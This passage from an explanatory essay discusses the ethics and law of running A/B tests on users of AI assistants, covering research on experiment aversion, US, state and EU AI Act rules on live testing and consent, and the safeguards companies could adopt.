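The Facebook and Zurich cases involved deception or hidden changes, so they don't show what people think of a harmless comparison. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of this question, with 5,873 people in total. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps when they insert a tube into a vein. Some people read that he prints the steps on every doctor's badge, and others that he puts them on a poster in every treatment room. A third group read that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other, then adopts whichever works better.

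People often approved of using the badge for everyone or the poster for everyone but disapproved of an experiment comparing the two, even when they had no reason to prefer either option. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, considers this inconsistent because the patients in the experiment get the same untested measures they would have got anyway, and the hospital learns which one works. She argues in a slide presentation on the research (Meyer, 2019) that organizations with captive audiences often have a duty to experiment on their own policies.

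Lack of consent doesn't explain well why people object more to experiments than to untested policies imposed on everyone, since neither involves asking them. According to the magazine Nautilus, fewer than 1% of people who read about a universal untested policy raised the issue of consent. Meyer's team suggests that an experiment makes people notice that those in charge don't know what works.

*Critical Condition*, by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, reaches the opposite conclusion from six studies. People judged a corporate experiment by its least acceptable policy. If they accepted every policy in it, they accepted the experiment, even with deception, unequal outcomes and no consent.

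Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, found a statistical problem in Meyer's work. Suppose 20 out of 100 people object to one policy and a different 20 object to another. Each policy then has 80% approval. If everyone who objects to a policy also objects to an experiment that includes it, an experiment comparing the two has only 60% approval, even though nobody objects to experimenting itself. After correcting for this, they found no aversion to experiments in the seven of Meyer's nine scenarios that they tested.

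Heck, Chabris and colleagues responded in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020) by asking each person about both policies and the experiment, which avoids the problem. Many people still objected to the experiment while approving of both policies. Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis then published *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023). Some people seem to dislike experiments as such, but how many depends heavily on the scenario, and these studies don't show how ChatGPT's users would feel.

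Meyer's argument is weaker when one option looks worse. It compares an experiment with imposing an untested policy on everyone, but a company with a working default can also keep that default. In the earlier example of a variant that is probably slightly worse, each answer in the test received 0.004 fewer thumbs-ups on average than it would have with no test. Gains to later users may still justify the experiment, but Meyer's comparison doesn't. Like Baas and colleagues' reply to Begg, her argument also fails if launching the variant to everyone would be unacceptable.

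Her argument fits Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 better, because Anthropic had given users the changes without a randomized comparison group.

### The law in late 2026

No general US federal law requires companies to get users' consent before running an A/B test. The closest Congress has come to requiring this is the DETOUR Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced in 2019, 2021 and 2023. It would have stopped online services with over 100 million users from sorting people into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without their informed consent. It would also have required these services to set up independent review boards and disclose experiments on engagement at least every 90 days. None of the three versions became law.

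Maryland law goes further than federal law by applying the Common Rule to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it. After the Facebook study, the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that the Maryland law covered companies like Facebook. But Maryland kept the federal definition of research, so a test that only guides a launch still isn't covered. This creates a bad incentive to keep findings secret, because publishing them makes a company look more like a researcher.

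States have also passed laws on chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI when a reasonable user could be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. New York has a similar law. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 but exempted peer support, which may allow a service like Koko. None of these laws requires a company to tell users that they are in an experiment.

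The EU's AI Act does regulate some live tests. Article 60 allows a company to test a high-risk system in real conditions before launch if it meets certain conditions. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. The main requirements are:

- The national authority must approve a testing plan, and silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law says otherwise.
- The company must register the test in an EU database. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.
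- The company must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The police have a limited exception.

For that consent, Article 61 requires the company to explain the test's purpose, duration and possible inconvenience, as well as the right to refuse. The company must also date and document each consent and give the person a copy. A one-point A/B test with 33,600 people in each group would need 67,200 such records.

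Few tests of general assistants would fall under these articles. Answering Tom's question about his deposit isn't a high-risk use, and a provider that swaps one chat model for another isn't testing a high-risk system before launch. An assistant built to screen job applicants would be a high-risk system.

Under the Act's timetable, Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Until then, a company can launch such a system without meeting those duties, so it probably has little reason to use a special procedure to test one. Article 50 requires providers to make clear that users are talking to an AI, but not which version.

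### Safeguards that companies could adopt

With so little law, protection depends mostly on what companies choose to do.

| Safeguard | Who uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Facebook, since 2014; Microsoft's research division | Reviewers work for the company |
| Outside review | OpenAI, for the study with MIT | Too slow for frequent product tests |
| Notice | OpenAI, when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks for a choice | Users may behave differently |
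| Opt-out from tests | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and xAI describe none | People who opt out may differ from those who stay |
| Opt-in panel | OpenAI, for the MIT study; it also promised an "alpha" phase | Volunteers may be more forgiving |
| Public register of tests | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and xAI describe none | Competitors can read it |

Under its 2014 policy, Facebook gave extra review to research on particular groups or on deeply personal subjects such as emotions. An AI company could send only some tests to a board, such as those that change the training reward or reach people in distress. Reviewing every test might also be affordable. If a company ran 1,000 tests a year and a reviewer spent two hours on each, the work would take about 2,000 hours, or one full-time job. The board would need the power to stop a test. Researchers didn't follow good advice from Zurich's committee, and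 OpenAI didn't follow good advice from its expert testers in April 2025.

Letting users opt out would make the company's test results somewhat less accurate. Suppose 70% of users approve of the default, both among those who opt out and among those who don't. The variant also has 70% approval among users who stay in the test, but only 50% among the 5% who opt out. The test would show a tie, but launching the variant to everyone would lower approval by one percentage point. That is a reason to keep studying people who opt out, using surveys or volunteers, but a weak reason to deny them the choice.

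A public register could list each test's dates, purpose, size and result, after a delay to protect commercial plans. It would be most useful for recording failures, which Torous says digital mental health companies often leave unpublished. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their mistakes after users had complained.

Companies could also tell people after a test which version they had, as Hurst recommends, without affecting how they behaved during it. If the provider discovered that the variant left out filing deadlines, it could write to everyone who had asked that variant a legal question, and Tom might still have time to claim his deposit.
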